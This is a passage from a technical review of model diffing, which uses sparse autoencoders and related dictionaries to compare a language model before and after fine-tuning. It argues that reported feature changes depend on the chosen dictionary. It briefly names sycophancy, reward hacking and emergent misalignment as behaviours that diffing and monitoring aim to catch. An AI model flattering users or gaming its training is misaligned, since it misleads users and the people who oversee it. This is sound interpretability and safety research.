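# Measuring model changes with learned features: when the result depends on the dictionary

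## What a learned feature basis is and how it measures change

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside an AI model between two versions. The versions are usually a language model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset. Behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task) often arise at this stage. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore present model diffing as a way to notice worrying internal changes before deployment. Researchers also use it to study distillation, in which one model learns from another, and to track how concepts form during a model's initial training.

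Comparing models with learned features commonly produces a list of features that grew stronger, weakened, or are new. Researchers get these features by training a second network on the model's internal activations. Another such network, trained with a different size or random start, may do just as well on the usual tests but produce a different list. Some of the listed changes may therefore result from the choice of second network rather than from a change in the model.

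### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation, which is often a few thousand entries long.

Single entries make poor units of analysis, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. Most work in this area assumes instead that a property of the text, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of directions:

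h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction for one property and f₁ is how strongly that property is present. The property itself is the feature.

A space with m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly tracks far more properties than that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proposed solution, superposition, in which the directions overlap but a suitable decoder can still recover each feature's value because few features are present at once. The paper's smallest example packs two features into a single dimension by setting h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is present on a small share p of inputs, independently of the other. h is positive when only f₁ is present and negative when only f₂ is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is zero, the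 same as when neither is present. With p at 5%, this happens on one input in 400, and a readout that keeps only the positive part of h (for f₁) or of −h (for f₂) explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

A method for recovering features should therefore have more directions than the space has dimensions, favor using few of them at a time, and include some nonlinearity.

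### The sparse autoencoder and its relatives

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Two equations define it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a code z, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. The function σ sets negative values to zero or, in some newer designs, everything below a learned threshold. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ĥ. Each column of W_dec is one direction, the whole set of columns is the dictionary, and its size is the number of columns. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given input. The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the following quantity,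 averaged over a large sample of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term adds up the latent strengths, so a larger λ makes the codes sparser but increases the error. Some designs replace this sparsity penalty with a hard limit on how many latents may be active.

Doubling the length of a direction and halving its latent's strength leaves ĥ unchanged, so training could shrink the penalty this way. Barez and colleagues explain that designers typically prevent this by fixing every direction's length at one. Measuring change also requires some such rule, because without one, a rise of 1 in a latent would have no fixed meaning.

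Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Roughly 12 million of those latents were live. Neither number is a count of the model's features, and the word "latent" is used to keep the two distinct. Google released Gemma Scope, its public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, with a warning that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

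Four other instruments recur in this literature.

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a model component's output from that component's input. The component is usually an MLP block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. A transcoder's latents therefore describe a step of computation instead of the state that an SAE's latents describe. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains latents only on the difference between an original block and its fine-tuned version, so every latent corresponds to a fine-tuning change by construction.

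A crosscoder is a dictionary for two models. It computes one shared code from both models' activations and gives each latent one direction per model. Researchers commonly call a latent specific to one model when its direction is long in that model and has close to zero length in the other. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for comparing a model with its own fine-tune.

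To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property and uses labelled examples to fit the direction along which activations best predict it. This method does not need a dictionary, but it cannot find a property that nobody thought to label. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a vector v that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They replace each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by taking the mean activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracting the mean on examples of the unwanted behaviour.

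### The measuring procedure

With an SAE, a measurement of change usually runs like this:

1. Run both versions of the model on the same inputs and record the activations at one layer, h₀ before the change and h₁ after it.
2. Encode both with the same dictionary to get the codes z₀ and z₁.
3. Subtract z₀ from z₁.
4. Rank the latents by how much they changed.
5. Attach verbal labels to the latents at the top.

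The dictionary often comes from the earlier version of the model and stays unchanged throughout, in which case it is a frozen dictionary. What this procedure leaves out follows from the equations. Write e for the reconstruction error; the decoder's constant term cancels, and

h₁ − h₀ = W_dec(z₁ − z₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

The ranked list describes only the W_dec term. Any change that fine-tuning made in a part of the space the dictionary reconstructs poorly is in the error term, so no label describes it.

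Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave far more widely. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tries to detect it during training and, as a baseline for its own method, applies a frozen SAE at every checkpoint, or saved stage, of the run. The researchers averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts, encoded the average, subtracted the original model's code, and divided by the length of the original model's average activation. Their dictionary had only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, so more than nine-tenths of a change in a random direction, by squared length, would fall outside what the decoder can produce. Fine-tuning does not push activations in random directions, and 256 well-placed latents may cover the ones that matter, but this is an assumption that the measurement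 cannot confirm.

The procedure involves four choices: the dictionary, the encoder, the ranking rule and the labels. Changing any of them can change the final list, even if the models and inputs stay the same.

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, sparsity, training data and random seed. A larger dictionary may have several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent (feature splitting), and a new seed can produce partly different directions. Researchers must also decide whether to freeze the dictionary or keep training it on the changed model.

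The encoder is nonlinear, and its thresholds can turn small changes in the activation into large changes in the code. Suppose a latent fires only when its input exceeds 1.00, and fine-tuning moves that input from 0.98 to 1.02. The latent's strength jumps from 0 to 1.02, although the activation barely changed. Because of this nonlinearity, the order of encoding and averaging also matters. If a latent with a threshold of 0 has an input of −1 on one prompt and +1 on another, encoding the two prompts and then averaging gives 0.5, whereas averaging first, as in the monitoring baseline, gives 0. The encoder also determines where in a text a latent is active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared pairs of Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same model and layer, matching their latents by the similarity of their directions. For a randomly drawn matched pair, agreement on which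 tokens to measure was only about 35 to 42%, and even latents with almost identical directions often gave different tokens.

A ranking rule can favour latents that change in strength, in how often they fire, or in whether they are active. If one latent's activation rises from 0 to 0.2 on every token, and another's rises from 5 to 9 on one token in a thousand, the first ranks higher by average change (0.2 against 0.004) and the second by largest single change. The second latent still fires equally often, so a ranking by frequency would show no change in it. Published methods use different rules. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, ranks latents partly by how often they flip between active and inactive. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that processes two models' written answers with a third model and looks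 for the largest difference in how often a latent fires.

A person or another language model usually labels a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found one in 80% of the top-scoring sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets drawn at random. People do respond to something real in the top-scoring sets, but a convincing description evidently does not show that the direction behind it is special.

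### A change of (1, 1) in three dictionaries

The choice of dictionary distorts the measurement most, as a small example can show. Suppose activations have just two entries and fine-tuning moved the average activation by (1, 1).

In a dictionary with directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the change in code is 1 for each direction. If the directions are labeled "legal language" and "politeness", a researcher will write that fine-tuning strengthened the two features equally.

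Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the directions c = (1, 1)/√2 and d = (−1, 1)/√2. The change along c is (1 + 1)/√2 = √2, or about 1.41, and the change along d is zero. If c is labeled "formal letters", the researcher will write that fine-tuning strengthened that feature and changed no others.

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly, so neither researcher has made a mistake. The length of the change is also the same in both, since √(1² + 1²) and √((√2)² + 0²) both equal √2, and so is a reading along any direction fixed in advance, for instance by a probe. But the published lists differ in how many features changed, which ones, and by how much. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to illustrate that when two perpendicular features are stored at an angle to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both, although no information is lost and the feature directions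 do not overlap.

Real dictionaries usually have more directions than the space has dimensions, and this adds another kind of freedom. Put c into the first dictionary beside a and b. The change (1, 1) now has infinitely many exact codes, all of the form (1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t) with t between 0 and 1. Three of them:

| Strength of a | Strength of b | Strength of c | Latents in use | Sum of strengths |
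|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty is lower for the bottom row, but an SAE may still produce a different code. Its encoder computes a code in a single pass, without searching for the one with the lowest penalty. More importantly, the SAE can use c only if c is in its dictionary, and that depends on training. Where legal language and politeness mostly occur together, one latent for the combination incurs a lower penalty than two separate ones, so training will tend to find c. Where they mostly occur apart, it will tend to find a and b. The two researchers could be studying the same model with dictionaries trained on different text.

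The model's features can also rotate. Suppose a feature's direction moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1)/√2 during fine-tuning, while its strength and role stay the same. In the frozen dictionary with directions a and b, latent a drops from 1 to 0.71 and latent b rises from 0 to 0.71. The list will show one feature weakening and another appearing, although the only change was in one feature's direction. Barez and colleagues count this among the sources of false positives in model diffing and note that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has changed direction.

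*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studies language models that have learned to handle images. It uses stage-wise diffing, which carries a dictionary over from the original model to the adapted one by training it further. The paper acknowledges that this method assumes particular features change without the whole representation rotating, and it tests the assumption by comparing decoder directions before and after. Dictionaries trained on text stayed close to the original at every layer, while those trained on images diverged from it in the early layers and aligned with it again deeper in the model. The researchers therefore used the text dictionaries for their comparisons. This was a sensible precaution, but it also means that the choice of training inputs affected which features they could follow.

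### Basis-dependent results

A result is basis-dependent if it changes when the dictionary is replaced with another of equal quality, while the models and inputs stay the same. In the example above, "two features rose" is basis-dependent, but "the average activation moved by √2" is not.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the general algebra for a simplified, linear autoencoder whose directions are perpendicular and of length one. If the columns of W are those directions and Q is any rotation, the rotated dictionary WQ reconstructs exactly as well as W, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, but its code is Qᵀz instead of z. A linear probe that uses the whole code can adjust for the rotation and make identical predictions, whereas a reading that relies on one or two latents may no longer work. The argument carries over only loosely to real SAEs,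 since rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They present the argument only as showing what can happen.

They found something similar in an experiment. They trained two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five rounds on text the models had generated, and trained control copies on the same amount of real text. On Pythia, the original SAE, kept frozen, reconstructed the activations less well than in the control, and the gap grew with each round. Training the SAE further on the new activations closed most of the gap. Probes on the full code then recovered, but probes restricted to the best one, two or five latents still performed worse than in the control. A researcher who looked only at the top latents might conclude that the model had lost information that was still there, spread over more latents. On Gemma, the pattern varied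 with the layer and the metric.

Dictionaries are usually judged to be of "equal quality" by their reconstruction error, the number of latents active at once, and how well the model still predicts text when ĥ replaces h. These criteria are lenient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen during training. They matched fully trained SAEs on the text-prediction measure. Across two sets of tests, the best of them trailed by 12 to 13% on explained variance, and by less than 5% on probing with a few latents and on causal editing. Since dictionaries with a frozen encoder or decoder come this close, similar scores are weak evidence that two ordinary dictionaries contain the same latents. Barez and colleagues also point out that the classical theoretical guarantees for recovering a true dictionary require nearly perpendicular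 directions, and that heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They advise treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

Basis dependence differs from ordinary measurement error because running more prompts doesn't reduce it. Error from using too few prompts shrinks as prompts are added, and repeated measurements settle around one value. The researchers with the two rotated dictionaries would still disagree after a million more prompts, because each would have a more precise estimate of a different value.

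A description can be partial and still be true. If a dictionary contains only the direction a, and leaves everything along b in the reconstruction error, its list will show one feature rising by 1. That list is incomplete, but someone who later adds b can extend it without withdrawing anything. "One thing changed" and "two things changed" cannot be merged this way when each is offered as a full account of the same movement. Both are true as statements about the codes in a particular dictionary, and the problem arises when the qualifier "in this dictionary" is dropped and they are read as claims about the model.

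A measured change still depends on the choice of dictionary even when the dictionary is frozen. Chopra argues that because the SAE's weights never change, any change in its latents after fine-tuning "reflects a genuine representational shift". This is correct in the narrow sense that a frozen encoder always gives the same code for the same activation, so a different code means a different activation. But an activation can also change without changing the code, if it moves below every threshold or within the reconstruction error. The argument also doesn't establish which latents should change or by how much, and two frozen dictionaries for the same model can differ on both.

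## Supervised fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B read through a frozen SAE

Chopra's study of fine-tuning depends on a frozen dictionary for most of its conclusions, which makes it a useful first case. The model is Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-following model from Google with 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers. Chopra fine-tuned four separate copies of it, each on one task:

- MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another
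- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse
- tool calling, where the model writes structured calls to software functions

The tool-calling copy had only 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each.

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for the Gemma 3 models. Chopra used them at layers 7, 13 and 22, in sizes of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents (16k, 65k and 262k), and never retrained them. At regular points during training, Chopra ran each copy on held-out examples from its own task and compared it with the original model in two ways. The first was the cosine similarity between the activations before and after, averaged over tokens. The second was the same average for the codes. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the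 end of training, with the largest dictionary, the results were:

| Fine-tuned copy | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, codes | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22.)

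Chopra concludes that there is a "massive hidden divergence" beneath the stable activations, arguing that a frozen SAE's latents can change only if the model did. But the activation similarity of 0.960 had already shown that the activations changed. Freezing the dictionary doesn't establish the stronger claim that the latent similarity of 0.557 indicates a larger change.

### How 0.960 and 0.557 can describe the same change

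A cosine of 0.96 sounds like almost no change, but it isn't. If an activation keeps its length and has a cosine of 0.96 with its old value, then

‖h₁ − h₀‖² = 2(1 − 0.96)‖h₀‖² = 0.08‖h₀‖²

and the difference vector is √0.08, or 28%, as long as the activation itself. At a cosine of 0.996 it is still 9% as long.

Cosine similarity also understates change when all activations share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the shared component, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, even though the difference between the two vectors is unchanged.

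The encoder in Chopra's SAEs does something similar when it subtracts a constant vector, learned in training, before computing the code. If that vector contains most of what the activations share, the codes will have a lower cosine than the activations even if the dictionary's directions are meaningless. If two vectors of equal length have a fraction s of their squared length in common, and the remaining parts have a cosine of c, the overall cosine is s + (1 − s)c. Setting this to 0.960 with c = 0.557 gives s = 0.91. So if a common vector made up 91% of the squared length, subtracting it would be enough to lower the cosine from Chopra's 0.960 to 0.557. The study doesn't check whether Gemma 3 1B has such a vector at layer 22, which would be easy to do by subtracting the average activation and computing the raw cosine again.

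The cosine falls further when latents cross the encoder's thresholds and switch on or off. Suppose a code has ten active latents, each with an input of 1.02 and a threshold of 1.00. Fine-tuning lowers four of those inputs to 0.98 and raises four other latents' inputs from 0.98 to 1.02. No input has moved by more than 0.04, but the codes before and after fine-tuning share only six of their ten active latents, so their cosine is 0.6. This is an extreme case, since real latents are often far from their thresholds.

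The comparison of codes also treats any two latents as unrelated, however similar their directions. The largest dictionary has 262,144 directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions, so many of them probably overlap. If one latent replaces another and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, that part of the code has a similarity of 0, even though the reconstructed activation hardly changes. Comparing the reconstructions instead of the codes would remove this effect.

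The codes may still contain extra information. At layer 22 the tool-calling copy moved slightly more than the safety copy by the raw measure (0.976 against 0.980), but its codes changed much less (0.873 against 0.707). Something other than the size of the change must explain this. It could be a real difference in what the two copies learned, or it could come from the test texts, because each copy was read on its own task and the tool-calling test set had only 13 examples.

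### The missing controls

The obvious control is to add a random vector with the same norm as the fine-tuning change to each original activation, encode the result with the same SAE, and compute the similarity between the new and original codes. If this also gave about 0.56, the low similarity would reflect the size of the change and the SAE's sensitivity. A result near 0.9 would be good evidence that fine-tuning had moved activations in directions the dictionary is particularly sensitive to.

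Data from GPT-2 give a rough idea of what to expect. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) compressed stored GPT-2 activations and read them with a frozen SAE. Crude four-bit rounding changed the activations by 46% of their length, and only 37% of the latents kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original strengths. A better four-bit method changed the activations by 10%, and nearly all latents stayed above 0.9. Chopra's 28% lies between 10% and 46%. The models and similarity measures differ, so these results can't establish what the random control would give on Gemma, but they show that large changes in a frozen code can occur without any training.

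Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, ran the matched control on rounding errors. They rounded a model's activations to a few bits at one point in the network, and separately added random noise with the same average size as the rounding error in every coordinate. They read both versions through SAEs. At four bits, rounding lowered total latent strength by 2.3%, while the noise raised it by 2.2%. At two bits, rounding lowered it by 4.5% and the noise raised it by 2.5%.

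The rise under noise comes from the encoder. Suppose a latent has an input of −0.5 and a threshold of 0, so it is inactive. Noise that adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability makes the input +0.5 half the time and −1.5 the other half. The average input is unchanged, but the average strength rises from 0 to 0.25 because a latent's strength can't go below zero. A list of features that "grew stronger" can therefore include latents that responded only to noise. Rounding has the opposite effect because it sets small values to zero, which removes part of the signal. The control was informative here because the real change and the random change had opposite signs.

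The same experiments support Chopra's starting point that high overall similarity can accompany serious damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of two sets of activations and equals 1 when they match up to rotation and scale. In the setting that damaged the model most, CKA was still 0.916, although perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, had risen to more than seven million times its original value. Researchers have good reason to look beyond a single similarity score, but a frozen SAE's readings mean little without the noise comparison.

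The frozen dictionary should also still reconstruct the changed activations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a case where it could not. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced CKA with the original model to 0.40, and the original dictionary "effectively collapses" on the new activations. The researchers compared features before and after fine-tuning only once they had added a training penalty that kept activations near their old values and reconstruction error low. Chopra's pipeline does not check reconstruction error. Its activations moved far less than CLIP's, so a collapse is unlikely, but the error may still have grown most at layer 22, where the codes changed most.

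The other missing control is a second dictionary of the same size. The closest substitute in the study is the set of three dictionary widths, which Chopra used to examine which features changed.

### Which features flipped

To find the affected features, Chopra first subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, token by token, and removed the average difference. Chopra then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the remaining differences varied most, pushed 500 original activations along each direction by one standard deviation, and counted how many latents switched on or off. Chopra called directions with unusually many switches "outlier directions". For each of those, Chopra took the ten latents that flipped most often and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that describes SAE latents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the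 labels into seven categories, including "Code", "Safety" and "Collateral" (oddities unrelated to the task).

So the flips come from simulated shifts along one direction at a time and may not be the flips that occurred between the two models. Removing the average difference also removes any change that fine-tuning made equally on every token. A general shift towards refusal, for instance, could largely disappear. Singular value decomposition also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, yet pushing activations along v can flip different latents from pushing them along −v.

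One result from this stage doesn't depend on the dictionary, because the calculation uses only the activations. The leading direction explained 79% of the variance in the MultiNLI copy's change at layer 7, but only 33% at layer 22. The share also fell in the other copies, from 68% to 17% for GSM8K, 89% to 20% for WildJailbreak and 75% to 18% for tool calling. The result is therefore the same at all three dictionary widths, as Chopra notes.

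The best-known claim from the study is that safety training mainly affects early layers, unlike the other tasks. Chopra bases it on the number of flipped features, which was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the safety copy. But the method takes exactly ten features per outlier direction, so the totals can only be multiples of ten:

| Fine-tuned copy | Layer 7, outlier directions | Layer 7, "flipped features" | Layer 22, outlier directions | Layer 22, "flipped features" |
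|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| WildJailbreak | 3 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Tool calling | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The ratio of 30 to 10 is therefore a ratio of three directions to one. It does not measure how many features fine-tuning disrupted in either layer.

It is also doubtful that the three directions are outliers. Chopra keeps just enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, and calls one an outlier if its flip count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Three directions can pass that test together only if there are at least ten to compare. For the safety copy at layer 7, the leading direction explains 89.3% of the variance, so there would be ten only if the next eight explained less than 0.7% between them. The three directions probably came from a fallback rule instead. When no direction passes the test, Chopra takes the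 five with the most flips, which would mean all of them if only three were kept. If so, the safety copy had no outlier direction at layer 7.

The similarity scores don't support the claim either. At layer 7, the safety copy stayed closer to the original than the MultiNLI and GSM8K copies did, in its activations (0.998 versus 0.996) and in its codes. Like the other copies, it changed much more at layer 22.

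Chopra also argues that fine-tuning is imprecise, because it flips features that have nothing to do with the task. An appendix repeats the analysis at each dictionary width, using the same model, inputs and fine-tuning. For the tool-calling copy at layer 22, the share of flipped features in the "Collateral" category fell from 42.5% with 16k latents to 26% with 65k and 12% with 262k. For the safety copy the share fell from 40% to 20% to 10%, and for GSM8K from 37% to 33% to 15%. MultiNLI had no trend (30%, 20%, 30%), and at layer 7 the GSM8K share rose from 30% to 50%.

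Chopra attributes the decline to larger dictionaries separating concepts that smaller ones lump together, and therefore uses the 262k version for the main analysis. This is plausible, since width does change which latents a dictionary contains. But it means that the measured amount of collateral disruption depends on the dictionary. If Google had released only the smallest dictionaries, the natural conclusion would have been that over 40% of the features disrupted by tool-calling training were irrelevant to it. There is no reason to think the decline stops at 262k.

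The percentages also come from short lists. "Code" is the largest category for MultiNLI at layer 22, but its 40% share is four latents out of ten. Interpreting that share requires knowing how often the classifier assigns "Code" to random latents from the same dictionary. This baseline matters even more for "Collateral", because Chopra's instructions made it the default for any feature that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities. If half of all latents in the dictionary would get that label, a 12% share would suggest that fine-tuning was rather well targeted.

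### What a fixed SAE rules out

Studies of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, use the same argument about frozen dictionaries and state it more carefully. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between eight and four bits. For each model, one frozen SAE encoded the activations on the same text before and after rounding. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its strengths before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

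On Gemma, 99.1% of the regularly active latents stayed above the cutoff at eight bits, 81.3% at seven, 51.3% at six, 27.7% at five and 12.4% at four. Perplexity improved by 5.6% at seven bits, so the usual quality check would not have revealed the loss of almost a fifth of these latents.

Duan acknowledges that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents, but replies that the SAE stays fixed, so "SAE-training variability is not the source of the feature changes we measure". This is correct about why two readings differ. Both use the same SAE and the same texts, so only the rounded weights can have caused the difference.

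Because the SAE is frozen, a change in the dictionary can't explain a difference between the readings before and after fine-tuning. But the size of that difference and the list of affected latents still depend on which dictionary the researcher froze. Another SAE, used for both readings, might have shown a larger change or none.

Changing an SAE's training seed doesn't alter the language model's activations, so measurements through a frozen SAE would show no difference. Yet when Yeung retrained the GPT-2 dictionary with a new seed, only 23.0% of the original's regularly active latents had a close counterpart in the new dictionary. Duan's 51.3% applies to one dictionary's latents, most of which might not exist in a retrained dictionary.

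Dictionaries that explain the same share of variance can differ widely in how many true directions they recover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three, including JumpReLU, the design of Chopra's SAEs, recovered only 7 to 9%. A frozen dictionary of that kind would be perfectly consistent, but it would describe most changes in terms of directions that the data did not contain.

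Duan's results suggest that the dictionary largely determines which latents appear damaged. A simple statistical model could use the latents' behaviour before rounding to predict which ones would survive six-bit rounding. Its accuracy score on Gemma was 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor was a latent's peak strength. Survival rose from 5% in the weakest quarter of latents to 92% in the strongest. Pruning, which sets small weights to zero instead of rounding them, damaged nearly the same latents.

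Duan concludes that weak features are vulnerable to any kind of compression, and this may well be true. But we learn little about what compression did from the list of lost latents, because we can predict that list so well without seeing the compressed model. It is mostly a list of the weak latents in that dictionary, and another dictionary will divide the same activations into strong and weak latents differently. The share of latents that survive also depends on the correlation cutoff. On Pythia at six bits, it is 80% at a cutoff of 0.80, 62% at 0.90, and 44% at 0.95.

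Duan includes a null test, which compares the original model with itself and finds perfect correlation for every latent. This would expose a bug in the pipeline, but it can't show how a frozen SAE responds to a meaningless change, because the model hasn't changed at all.

The order of the results is more reliable than their size. Fewer bits meant fewer surviving latents in both of Duan's models. Yeung ranked 15 versions of the GPT-2 activations with a frozen SAE, and also by retraining an SAE on each version and counting the latents that reappeared, which takes much more compute. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.982. But the distance between the original and altered activations achieved a correlation of 0.979 with the retraining test, and their average cosine achieved 0.982, so the dictionary gave no advantage in ranking changes by severity.

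The frozen reading is exactly right for one purpose. Someone who has built a safety monitor on a particular published SAE and plans to run it on a quantized model needs to know whether that SAE's latents still behave as before. Duan's figures show whether they do, and other dictionaries are irrelevant to that question.

Retraining the dictionary after the change doesn't avoid the problem. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new SAEs on pruned models. At low levels of pruning, 50 to 80% of latents matched one in the original model's dictionary, while dictionaries that differed only in their seed matched on an average of 2.8%. They take this gap as confirmation that they measured real effects of pruning. The gap shows that the matches aren't chance, but not that pruning caused the other 20 to 50% to disappear. Under a different matching rule,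 Yeung lost 29.5% of latents by changing one stored value in a million by the smallest possible amount and retraining with the same seed.

### Labels from random models and random dictionaries

The claims about "Code" and "Collateral" features also assume that a latent's label identifies something the model learned. Researchers often test labels automatically by having a language model use a latent's description to predict where the latent will fire, then scoring how accurate those predictions are.

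Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the trained versions had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. In a further control, the model received new random noise in place of every token, even when a token repeated, and the scores were close to chance.

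Random networks probably score well because they keep different words distinct. If a latent fires only on one word, "fires on this word" describes it accurately, and a network needs no training to produce such a latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In later layers, latents became less tied to single tokens in trained models but not in random ones. They claim only that an average label score can't establish that SAEs find more in trained models.

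*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the dictionary and kept the trained model. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Its labels predicted firing with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing. A cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which leaves training room to improve it. A stricter version kept the encoder completely random, apart from its thresholds, and did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Label accuracy therefore depends on the dictionary, but a dictionary whose directions stay close to their random starting values can have labels almost as accurate as a fully trained one's.

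Repeating the labelling doesn't expose the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the automatic test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, and the scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. But the test could not reliably distinguish SAEs with slightly different designs, because the differences between designs were no clearer than those between training seeds.

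Chopra's flipped features are also hard to interpret because labels usually describe the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, while a flip happens at the threshold, where the latent is barely active or just inactive. A latent labeled "Python syntax" may fire strongly on Python and very weakly on many other things, such as numbered lists or quotation marks. If training on sentence pairs switches that weak response on or off, the latent is listed as a disrupted "Code" feature, even if the model's handling of code has not changed.

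## Dictionaries of different sizes for the same model

The "collateral" share of Chopra's disrupted features shrank as the dictionary grew. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied how a dictionary's contents depend on its size. They trained eight SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using the same text and sparsity penalty and doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also compared two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

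A set of features is called canonical if it is unique (no other set would do equally well), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). If SAEs found a canonical set, the choice of dictionary would hardly matter. Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find one.

The usual quality measures improve slowly with dictionary size. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary preserved 91.5% of the model's text-prediction performance (relative to setting the activations to zero), and the largest preserved 98.0%. The last doubling in size added only 0.2 percentage points, as did moving from the smaller Gemma dictionary to the larger one. By these measures, there is little reason to prefer a large dictionary over one half its size.

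### Stitching two dictionaries together

A larger dictionary may contain information that a smaller one lacks, or it may divide the same information differently. To find out which, Leask and colleagues moved latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
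3. If it is above the threshold, call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it would represent the same information twice, so link it to every similar latent in the smaller dictionary.
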